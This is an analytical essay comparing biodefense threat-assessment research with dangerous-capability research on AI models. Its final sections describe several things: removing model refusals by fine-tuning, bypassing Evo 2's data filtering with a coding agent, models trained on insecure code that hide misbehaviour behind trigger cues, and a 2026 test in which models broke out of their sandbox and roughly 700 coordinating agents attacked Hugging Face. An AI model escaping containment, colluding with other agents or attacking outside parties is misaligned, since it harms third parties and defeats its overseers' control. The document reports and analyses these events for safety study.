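# The biodefense research paradox and its parallel in dangerous-capability research on AI

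## The argument that defensive biology produces offensive knowledge

The biodefense research paradox is the claim that research to defend against biological weapons unavoidably produces knowledge useful for attack. Arms-control specialists made this argument against the American biodefense programs that expanded after the anthrax letters of 2001. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to experiments that draw out dangerous abilities in AI models to guard against those abilities.

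In the 1990s, Russian scientists altered the anthrax bacterium, and the new strain killed hamsters that had received Russia's standard vaccine. American officials wanted to test their own vaccine against the strain, but Russia refused to share it. In his 2004 article *Biological Threat Assessment*, the arms-control analyst Jonathan Tucker described a secret Defense Intelligence Agency plan to recreate it. Doing so would let officials test the vaccine, but it would also give an American laboratory a bacterium that might defeat the vaccine, teach a few more people how to make it, and give foreign governments a reason to wonder what else the laboratory was doing.

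Threat assessment, or threat characterization, means studying, and sometimes making, possible biological weapons to learn what defenses a country needs. The reasoning behind it dates from the Second World War. In 1942 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences thought it obvious that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense", and the British government agreed. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) traces a "leap in logic" to that moment, when planners accepted that biological warfare was probable, stopped estimating how likely anyone was to use it, and studied only what it could do.

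### What the treaty permits

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 member states. Article I, in the text that UNODA reproduces, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same vial can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Article I also bans weapons and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no peaceful exemption.

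Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, emphasizes the word "designed" in the treaty. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone intends to stir paint with it. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that the treaty has no exemption for defensive delivery devices because one would have let any country build all the components of a weapon in the name of defense. American federal law does exempt delivery systems with a protective purpose, and Enemark thinks this difference may explain why some officials believed they could lawfully test a copied Soviet bomblet.

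Article I does not mention research. The American position on research came earlier, with President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM-35, signed by Henry Kissinger, confined the program to defensive work but allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that were "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". NSDM-35 did not list the experiments that qualified. Six years later, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the White House in *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* that the treaty did not specify its peaceful purposes either, and that officials would have to judge types and quantities case by case.

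On that basis, Enemark thinks the copied anthrax strain was probably lawful, because the threat already existed and the plan called for a gram or less. But he thinks that making a pathogen defenders have only imagined presumptively breaks the treaty. In 1989 David Huxsoll, the commander of the US Army's medical biodefense institute, called the idea of making new pathogens merely to try out treatments "absurd". By the time Enemark wrote, several US agencies were doing or planning work in areas that Huxsoll had ruled out.

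### Tucker's case against threat assessment

In 2004 the Bush administration asked for about $7.6 billion for civilian biodefense, compared with $414 million in 2001. The Department of Homeland Security was setting up a center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to characterize threats in the laboratory. Officials hoped to develop drugs and vaccines more quickly after a new threat was discovered. Tucker thought the plan would worsen the dangers it was meant to reduce.

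Tucker first argued that the research agenda was based on an overestimate of terrorists' skills. Al-Qaeda's efforts were rudimentary and limited to ordinary anthrax and ricin, a plant toxin. No state had ever passed a finished biological weapon to terrorists, and one that did would risk retaliation and loss of control. The record up to then supported him. Malet and Rogers, in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, recall that the well-funded Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax but used a harmless strain. They also quote Ayman al-Zawahiri, a founder of al-Qaeda, who wrote that his side noticed biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". But Tucker was describing 2004, and he allowed that better-equipped terrorists might emerge some day. His objection also has little force when the threat comes from governments, since the Soviet Union had done extensive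 work on engineered pathogens.

Even a capable enemy may not build what the defender expects. Tucker calls this error mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary would approach a technical problem just as the analyst would. The Allies made it during the Second World War. Okutani cites a January 1944 estimate in which analysts thought it "safe to assume" that the Germans had more advanced anthrax bombs. Germany had almost no program, and Japan, which did have one, was dropping plague-infested fleas. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) shows that defenders also underestimate threats. Western intelligence underrated the Soviet program until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and it missed Iraq's main production plant before the 1991 Gulf War. This history supports Tucker's view that defenders predict badly, but it doesn't justify inferring that a threat they failed to predict must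 be small.

Tucker worried more about laboratory staff stealing pathogens than about outsiders breaking in. A culture fits in a small plastic vial, new funding had drawn thousands of scientists into the field, and background checks had not kept spies out of the CIA or the FBI. He already suspected that someone with experience inside biodefense had prepared the anthrax in the 2001 letters. When the government later accused an Army biodefense scientist, the arms-control specialist Elisa Harris (2008) pointed out that genetic analysis matched the powder to a formulation that Fort Detrick had first made.

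Tucker's remaining worry was how other governments would react. In a biological security dilemma, one state's defensive work looks offensive to others, who respond in kind, and all end up less secure. Tucker cites a 1976 book by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who helped popularize the general concept. The dilemma arises in biology because outsiders can see something of a rival's laboratories and skills but not its intentions, and a cautious government plans for what the rival could do. A Homeland Security official, Gerald Parker, had promised that the new center would not enhance pathogens for "what-if" studies and would act only on validated information that someone else might have done so. Tucker replied that foreign governments might take even this promise for a cover story and start their own programs, which could be defensive at first but gather momentum and become offensive.

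The US government judges other countries in the same way. Enemark cites a 2005 State Department report that listed published Chinese studies of bacterial aerosols as a reason for concern. A year earlier, the deputy director of the Fort Detrick center had summed up the center's own tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Before the 1991 Gulf War, anthrax antibodies in captured Iraqi soldiers reportedly helped persuade the US military that Iraq might use anthrax, since a wary opponent can see vaccination as preparation for an attack.

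Restricting access to laboratories and keeping vulnerabilities secret help prevent leaks, but they also increase suspicion. After 2001 the United States tightened access to its laboratories to prevent theft, which made them harder for outsiders to inspect.

Tucker wanted the president to renounce creating new and more dangerous pathogens for threat assessment. But he would still have permitted rare tests of standard drugs and vaccines against engineered strains that other countries had already made, if the president authorized each test after an interagency review. The Russian anthrax strain fits that exception, so in that case he objected mainly to the secrecy.

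### Knowledge, physical agents and suspicion

The word "unavoidably" makes the paradox a strong claim. Threat assessment produces knowledge, physical agents and suspicion, and the word fits some of these better than others.

Defensive and offensive biology overlap most in the knowledge they require. Koblentz observes that the materials, equipment, skills and facilities used in peaceful biology can also be used for hostile purposes, and that the capabilities behind a weapons program are "virtually identical" to those behind a defensive one. Enemark makes a similar point about subject matter. Developing a countermeasure requires learning how a germ causes disease, evades the immune system, resists drugs and spreads. A weapon maker has to learn the same things, and studying how a drug fails inevitably teaches something about how to make it fail.

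Malet and Rogers go further and argue that an adequate defense first requires somebody to create and test offensive weapons. The wartime record is evidence against this. The first approved American biological warfare project was a vaccine against rinderpest, a cattle plague. According to Okutani, researchers had stockpiled and improved the vaccine before anyone considered the virus as a weapon, and it was the only successful vaccine the wartime effort produced. The large offensive program of the following decades did much less for defense. By 1969 it had produced over a thousand pounds of dry, lethal agent but few usable medical countermeasures.

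Defensive research can avoid dangerous agents more easily than dangerous knowledge. A vaccine maker usually needs the natural germ but does not have to create a more dangerous strain. For about two decades after 1969, US Army policy prohibited the development of a more virulent strain "under any circumstance", and the program used genetic engineering to look for weaker strains that would be safer in the laboratory or in a vaccine. On roughly $23 million a year, in 2006 dollars, its scientists worked on vaccines and treatments for the main threats, and with Argentine colleagues they produced a vaccine against Argentine hemorrhagic fever. They also ran aerosol tests and identified resistant strains, so the program still accumulated dual-use knowledge. Okutani concedes that it is not at all clear from public documents whether this modest effort kept pace with Soviet genetic engineering. Some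 protection requires no work with pathogens. Koblentz points to buildings with air filters and positive pressure, which work against any agent.

Suspicion is likely, and openness seems to reduce but not eliminate it. The same American program was unclassified, published around 100 papers a year in the 1980s and took in foreign scientists. Yet Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's renunciation, although Nixon had ordered the destruction of the whole stockpile. A government that dismisses evidence that a weapons program has ended can also doubt that a vaccine trial is defensive. Suspicion depends on the rival as well as the project, and a country that gave up threat assessment altogether would still face some.

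The paradox therefore holds in a weak form. Defensive research yields some knowledge that an attacker could use, but it need not yield new weapons.

### The case for laboratory evidence

In the best-known defense of threat assessment, *Biological threat characterization research*, Petro and Carus (2005) observe that the officials who divide up the budget rarely get clear or timely intelligence. The list of conceivable threats keeps growing, because advances in the life sciences could strengthen state programs and terrorists may pursue crude but effective methods. Petro and Carus want officials to use experimental data about actual hazards to decide which threats are real and which matter most. They therefore welcomed the Homeland Security program that Tucker opposed.

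This is hard to dismiss. A government that forgoes the experiments still assesses threats, but with more guesswork. Koblentz reported that the open literature names some thirty pathogens with the properties of a mass-casualty weapon, and that licensed vaccines existed at the time for only two of the most dangerous. Most countermeasures work against only one agent. By his figures, a new vaccine took eight to ten years and $300–400 million, whereas turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three years. A defender who waits for proof that an enemy has a new weapon may start most of a decade late, and one who develops a vaccine for the wrong pathogen may waste the money.

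Expert opinion is a poor substitute for data. Okutani reports that when Homeland Security ranked 28 human pathogens for its first risk assessment, the assessors found no published scientific basis for some accepted beliefs about them. Research at the center has also proved useful at least once, when it identified a threat to the water supply that officials could counter by changing a standard such as a temperature setting. They issued the revision without publicizing the reason. That threat might have been identified through paper studies, but finding out whether a particular vaccine stops a particular altered strain takes an experiment.

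To address the concern about speed, Tucker wanted money for drugs that work against many agents and for an industry able to develop a treatment for a new germ within weeks or months. He cited the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, in which scientists quickly identified the virus and developed a diagnostic test and a candidate vaccine. Enemark was less sure, because nobody had designed the SARS virus to escape detection or disguised its release. Their disagreement matters because there is little reason to create possible future pathogens now if general-purpose defenses can arrive fast enough.

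The two sides hold fairly similar views on strains that already exist. They disagree about future threats, which Petro and Carus also want to validate but Tucker would not create. Okutani agrees with the critics on one point, that a defender who assumes others see the same possibilities may take the technology further than anyone else has, and so "expand the threat space". Okutani thinks this happened during and after the Second World War.

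### When the research pays

A small calculation helps to show what the two sides are disputing. It is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the chance, in a given year, that an adversary causes some harm anyway. Let r be the chance that the research adds, through leaks, theft or imitation. Let s be the share of the loss that the research averts, by way of better vaccines, drugs or detectors. If the harm would cost L, the expected loss is qL without the research and (q + r)(1 − s)L with it. The second figure is smaller than the first when

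q × s > r × (1 − s)

If q is 1% and s is 30%, the left side is 0.3%, and the research is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.43%, or one chance in 233.

Each of Tucker's objections concerns one of the three variables. If terrorists lack the skills, q is low. At 0.1%, with s unchanged, the ceiling on r drops to about 0.043%. If defenders guess wrongly what an enemy will build, s is low. At 5%, with q back at 1%, the ceiling is about 0.053%. If both objections hold, r has to stay below roughly one in 19,000. His objections about insiders and worried rivals imply that r is high. Petro and Carus can be read as arguing that s is large, but only with data. With s at 60% and q at 1%, the research would still break even with r as high as 1.5%.

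The Russian anthrax strain was a comparatively easy case under this formula because its makers had already published their results. An American copy therefore added little to public knowledge, and r covered mainly the risk from one more laboratory holding the organism. For a pathogen that nobody has made before, r also has to include the risk from inventing it.

The formula is simplified in two ways that favor the research: all harms count as equal in size, and the new defenses work as well against a leaked agent as against the enemy's own. If the leaked agent would do ten times the damage, the ceiling in the first example falls from 0.43% to 0.043%. If it would do equal damage but get past the defenses entirely, the ceiling falls to 0.3%.

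The formula also covers only a single year, while an arms race raises q over time. With s at 30%, the research stops yielding a net benefit once foreign reactions push q from 1% to about 1.43%, even if nothing leaks. If rivals' programs raise q by a twentieth of its value each year, it will reach that level in eight years, about as long as Koblentz allows for developing one vaccine.

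## The record of biodefense programs and pathogen-enhancement research

The historical record contains too few cases to establish how likely a defensive program is to arm an attacker or alarm a rival. The public knows about some of these cases only through journalists, a defector or a criminal investigation that never reached trial.

### Three secret American projects

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret threat-assessment projects. Project Jefferson was the Defense Intelligence Agency's plan to recreate the Russian anthrax strain. In Project Clear Vision (1997–2000), the CIA paid the research contractor Battelle to build Soviet-designed bomblets and test how well they would disperse germs, using harmless stand-ins. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tried to find out whether a terrorist could assemble an anthrax plant from commercial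 equipment without any government noticing. The plant produced two pounds of harmless bacteria.

Enemark warns that one team of journalists appears to be the only public source on the projects. It is unclear even whether scientists had made the Jefferson strain, because Tucker describes a plan, while Enemark writes as if they already had.

Clear Vision drew the strongest legal objection. Government lawyers and officials disagreed about it before the tests began. Some saw no breach of the treaty without an intent to attack, while others answered that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". The Bush administration later defended all three projects as protective. Critics replied that Article I has no protective exemption for delivery devices. Enemark adds that the article forbids even keeping such a device, so a government museum could not lawfully display one. The critics have the better case on the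 wording of the treaty.

Bacchus is harder to judge because its bacteria were harmless and the quantity was small, but the same equipment could have made anthrax. Enemark calls the project's legality "at best questionable". That may be too severe, since manufacturers had designed the parts for ordinary industry, although the assembled plant imitated a weapons factory.

The United States set its own guidelines on December 23, 1975, when President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, issued a memorandum listing the activities the government would treat as peaceful. The list covered vaccines, masks, air filters, detectors and "vulnerability studies", along with research on detecting other countries' weapons work. It did not include creating new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons.

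Tucker concludes that the secret studies "clearly exceeded the limits" in the memorandum. "Clearly" seems too strong for two of the three. Checking whether a vaccine fails against a known strain is plausibly a vulnerability study, a term Scowcroft left undefined, and Bacchus could count as detection research. The stronger complaint is about procedure, because Scowcroft reserved changes to the list for the president. By Tucker's account, parts of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies nevertheless adopted a broader reading without informing Congress, and some classified work went ahead without the full knowledge of the National Security Council staff.

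### Declarations and inspections

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange confidence-building measures, yearly declarations of their biodefense programs and facilities, and extended the system in 1991. Few countries submit the declarations, and Enemark rates most of those submitted as poor. The United States had long presented its declarations as the model for others, but they omitted all three projects. Tucker reports that the administration, in justifying the omission, seemed to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA. That would excuse leaving out Clear Vision but not Jefferson or Bacchus, because the agencies behind both belong to the Defense Department.

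The news broke weeks after the United States had rejected a draft protocol to the treaty. Negotiators had worked for six years on the text, which would have made declarations mandatory and added inspections. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2012), American officials argued that the protocol would miss some cheaters and endanger biodefense programs and the drug industry. Most other governments thought it could protect legitimate secrets and still increase confidence. Tucker writes that American officials worried, among other things, that visitors might compromise classified threat assessments.

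The point about cheaters had some merit. In 1973, shortly after signing the BWC, the Soviet Union set up a weapons program inside Biopreparat, which outsiders knew as a state pharmaceutical complex that made vaccines. Inspectors would have found much of the same equipment in a real vaccine business. But a government that refuses inspections partly to protect secret projects can hardly expect other countries to assume that the projects are harmless.

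Some secrecy is justified, since a published account of how a vaccine fails would also help an attacker. Tucker proposed a compromise in which the United States would declare every biodefense project, including the classified ones, but leave out sensitive technical detail. Any agency that wanted more secrecy would have to justify it. Rivals mostly want to know that a project exists and why, whereas an attacker needs the results, so a declaration can often inform rivals without helping attackers. The compromise would have suited Project Jefferson well. Declaring Clear Vision would have meant announcing that the United States was building a device the treaty may ban, which might have given officials a useful reason to reconsider the project.

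The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. In December 2022 its members set up a working group on verification, transparency and related measures, and asked it to finish before the next review conference, due no later than 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty using an AI verification system. This was a considerable change from the American position in 2001.

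### Suspicion in Moscow and Boston

The Soviet program is the most serious known case of a rival misreading American biodefense. The Soviets kept their program going partly because they believed the American one was a cover for weapons work. Consistent with this account, Ken Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence against threat assessment in particular. For most of those years the American program was largely unclassified and Army policy ruled out making more virulent strains, so the program the Soviets distrusted was fairly restrained. Some Soviet officials and scientists also had an interest in believing that the Americans were cheating. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological directorate, and the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov both pushed for biological weapons,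 and military leaders with a stake in the program resisted when Mikhail Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin tried to shut it down.

Alibek changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. He moved to the United States the next year, so he is not a neutral witness, but the visit seems to have persuaded him after two decades of official assurances had failed to.

Biodefense can also arouse suspicion at home. When Boston University built a maximum-containment laboratory, the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, some local residents suspected that scientists there would secretly develop weapons. No good evidence supported that charge, but the residents had reasons to distrust the project. In January 2005 the *Boston Globe* reported that the university had been slow to disclose a possibly lethal exposure at one of its existing laboratories. Two years later,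 a National Research Council panel judged a key federal analysis of the new laboratory's risks "not sound and credible". A comparable laboratory in Galveston, Texas, met little opposition. The two were planned for similar work, so the difference probably owed much to local politics and public trust in the institutions.

The Boston dispute involved city residents, so it is weak evidence of how governments behave. Neither Tucker nor Enemark names a country that began a weapons program because of Jefferson, Clear Vision or Bacchus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that growing American biodefense research appeared to be encouraging similar research abroad, but outbreaks and fear of terrorism could have had the same effect. The record therefore supports Tucker's prediction of suspicion much better than his prediction of an arms race.

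### The anthrax letters

The main evidence of leakage from biodefense is a single crime. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's medical biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, had acted alone in mailing them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

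Investigators had used genetic markers to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed this work and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, including records of his late nights in the laboratory.

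If the FBI was right, a trusted insider in the defensive program carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history, and insiders were the threat that worried Tucker most. But the flask held spores of an ordinary laboratory strain that the institute used to test vaccines, so Tucker's proposed ban on creating more dangerous pathogens would not have prevented the attack. Preventing it would have required closer control of staff and materials, or giving up a kind of vaccine testing that even the critics of threat assessment accept.

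One attack in the 32 years between Nixon's renunciation and the letters is a rate of about 3% a year. That is far above the 0.43% ceiling in the first worked example, but the example assumed that a leak would do as much damage as an enemy's attack, and these letters killed five people. A single event is also a poor basis for a rate, and the number of insiders has since grown. The attack probably came from inside biodefense, and it led the government to give many more people the same kind of access. By June 2004, Tucker notes, the government had cleared 11,000 people at more than 300 facilities to work with the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins.

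### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread. Enemark describes a 2003 case in which defensive work led to such research in stages. A government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated a published Australian experiment that had made mousepox more dangerous, and found that a combination of antiviral drugs could protect mice, which offered some hope of treating an altered smallpox virus. The team then applied the same technique to cowpox, a related virus that can infect people, creating a new hazard in order to learn how easily someone else might create one.

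The argument became far more public in 2011, over the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die. The experiments showed that airborne spread between mammals was possible, but they did not show whether the viruses would spread among people or how likely such a virus was to evolve in nature.

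In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers paused similar experiments the following month. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in full in May and Fouchier's in June. By then it was widely known that the experiment could succeed, which was already useful to anyone thinking of trying it.

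Supporters said that knowing which genetic changes mattered would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the information, and pointed out that a natural virus might reach the same result through different changes. They also feared accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used data on laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did such work. Fouchier answered that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would be expected less than once in billions of years.

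Lipsitch and Inglesby's range depends on rough assumptions about whether one infected worker would start an outbreak. Fouchier's figure holds only if several layers of protection work almost perfectly, which is hard to believe given human error. Even at the low end of the critics' range, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing two million people amounts to 200 expected deaths per laboratory per year. The promised improvements in surveillance and vaccines would have to outweigh those deaths.

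### The American policy of July 2026

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing such projects case by case. President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, set permanent rules.

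The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- weakening immunity or the protection that a vaccine gives;
- making an agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
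- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ban applies when an experiment seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". A new independent body must first review any project that only might reach one of the outcomes, to make sure it stays outside the ban. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, but agency heads can ask for it to be finished within 30 days if they think the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security". Nothing in the text states that this faster route lifts the ban.

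On a plain reading, the ban would cover the ferret experiments. It might also cover Jefferson, although the policy permits developing medical defenses against biological weapons. Tucker would have allowed Jefferson with the president's approval. The ban probably wouldn't cover Clear Vision and Bacchus because both used harmless bacteria. The policy regulates work on biological agents but not bomblets, which the treaty covers.

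The new review body partly addresses one of Tucker's complaints. In 2004 he objected that agencies judged the legality of their own biodefense work and that the government's biosecurity board could not examine classified projects. The new rules apply to government laboratories and have no general exception for classified research. But the funding agencies set up the review body, and its recommendations to them are only advisory.

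Purely computational research is exempt, even when it designs new agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Computational work can carry risks without producing any organism. Enemark quotes a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory who simulated smallpox attacks and said the results would be "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands. The simulations had also helped officials compare vaccination plans.

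Some scientists think the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said it would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease, as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). There is some support for her worry in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), which reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable.

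Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, told a reporter whose article SEJ excerpted that the possible ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The ban covers only federally funded work, so a private company can still fund an experiment that the government will not. According to the policy, stopping this would take a new law.

Much therefore depends on how agencies interpret the definitions. The policy gave them 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and until January 16, 2027 to issue their own implementing rules. No guidance seems to have appeared by early December, though a recent notice may not yet have circulated widely. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, is keeping its flagged projects on hold until its own requirements are ready, according to its *USG Policy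 for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

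## What dangerous-capability research on AI has found and what harm it has done

Dangerous-capability research on AI draws out, measures or deliberately creates harmful abilities or tendencies in models in order to guard against them. Developers and outside evaluators test models with safeguards reduced, train them further to see how dangerous they could become, and build models with deliberate faults. The documented damage so far has come from the tests themselves, during which models attacked real companies. There is much less evidence that anyone has misused the results.

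### Testing models with safeguards reduced

A refusal shows that a model's safety training works, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Evaluators therefore rely on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do by prompting it, giving it tools, training it further or switching off its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but scored above human experts after further training.

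A capability test mainly produces a score. Evaluators also keep the questions and records of what the model did, which in a hacking test can include working attacks. An attacker can learn little from the score alone except which model to try, but a developer may decide to add safeguards because of it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but it strengthened its safeguards because its tests could no longer rule this out. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's announcement, which called the step "precautionary and provisional" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

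For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. They thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, but found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on two of the three most common sets. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, is so hard that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. A low score on a question set is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because answering questions differs from working in a laboratory.

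Many of the other tests were too poorly described for outsiders to judge. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one threshold for significant added risk was apparently five times that score, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went above 100%. They accepted that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but thought companies also left out harmless information that readers needed. Four of the eight companies had published nothing about whether they ran biological tests. Companies have a motive to test lightly, because a worrying result can delay a product.

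The published tests also largely left out manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought settling the matter would probably take trials with real laboratory work. Hong and colleagues have since run one with 153 novices. They reported in 2026 that those with AI help did about 1.4 times as well across the tasks, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial could not rule out that AI made no difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

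### Training a model toward its worst case

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. So before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI simulated a skilled attacker with perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

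The team easily cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities, but had more trouble making the model more dangerous. They compared it with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

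The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither altered version reached "High", and the company released the ordinary model. But the result covers only the training methods of 2025, and the model will still be available to people with better ones. OpenAI also argued that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the tests. The team had not given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a single release, but it could justify each release in a long series while the overall risk kept rising.

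This kind of research creates a more dangerous model. OpenAI did not release the altered versions, but it published an outline of the method and one new set of test questions. Wallace and colleagues judged that the value of openness outweighed the little help such a general outline would give attackers.

A more detailed publication can help readers repeat the work. In March 2026 Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to reproduce a published red-team result, in which researchers had attacked the genetic-sequence model Evo 2 to find its weaknesses. Evo 2's developers had left dangerous material out of its training data. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Lukosiute got past that protection in two days for about the price of a games console. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes the case study, which came from the Centre for the Governance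 of AI (GovAI).

This one case is not enough to confirm that coding agents are "a major biosecurity risk", despite the newsletter's headline. Lukosiute already had the relevant engineering skills, and the study included no comparison attempt without the agent or without the earlier paper. It was also a computer experiment, so it did not show that anyone could make a working virus. But it does suggest that filtering the training data gives an open-weight model only weak protection, and that people outside a field can now quickly repeat that field's red-team results.

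### Models with deliberate faults

A model organism in biology is a species, such as the fruit fly, that scientists study to learn about other species. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed an AI version, a model trained to have a specific fault so that researchers can study it. They wanted to learn how deception and similar faults arise, and which remedies work, before such faults appeared in more powerful systems.

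Earlier work had found that training a model on insecure computer code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2026, Dubiński, Betley, Sztyber-Betley and their coauthors reported that standard remedies removed this behavior from ordinary conversations, but that particular cues could bring it back. *Five Things* also summarizes their paper. Models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code still misbehaved if a user asked for answers in a certain programming format. Some instructions meant to suppress the bad behavior became cues for it. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions might well declare it safe.

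This work produces a faulty model and the data and method for making another. The danger depends mostly on what the model can do. A weak chatbot that gives bad advice is of little use to an attacker, but the same fault in a skilled hacking agent could be serious. None of the 2026 incidents described below involved a deliberately faulty model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. The company had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The models were not supposed to have internet access. They could install software only through an internal server, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

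Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents (running copies of the models) that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although each was supposed to be working alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

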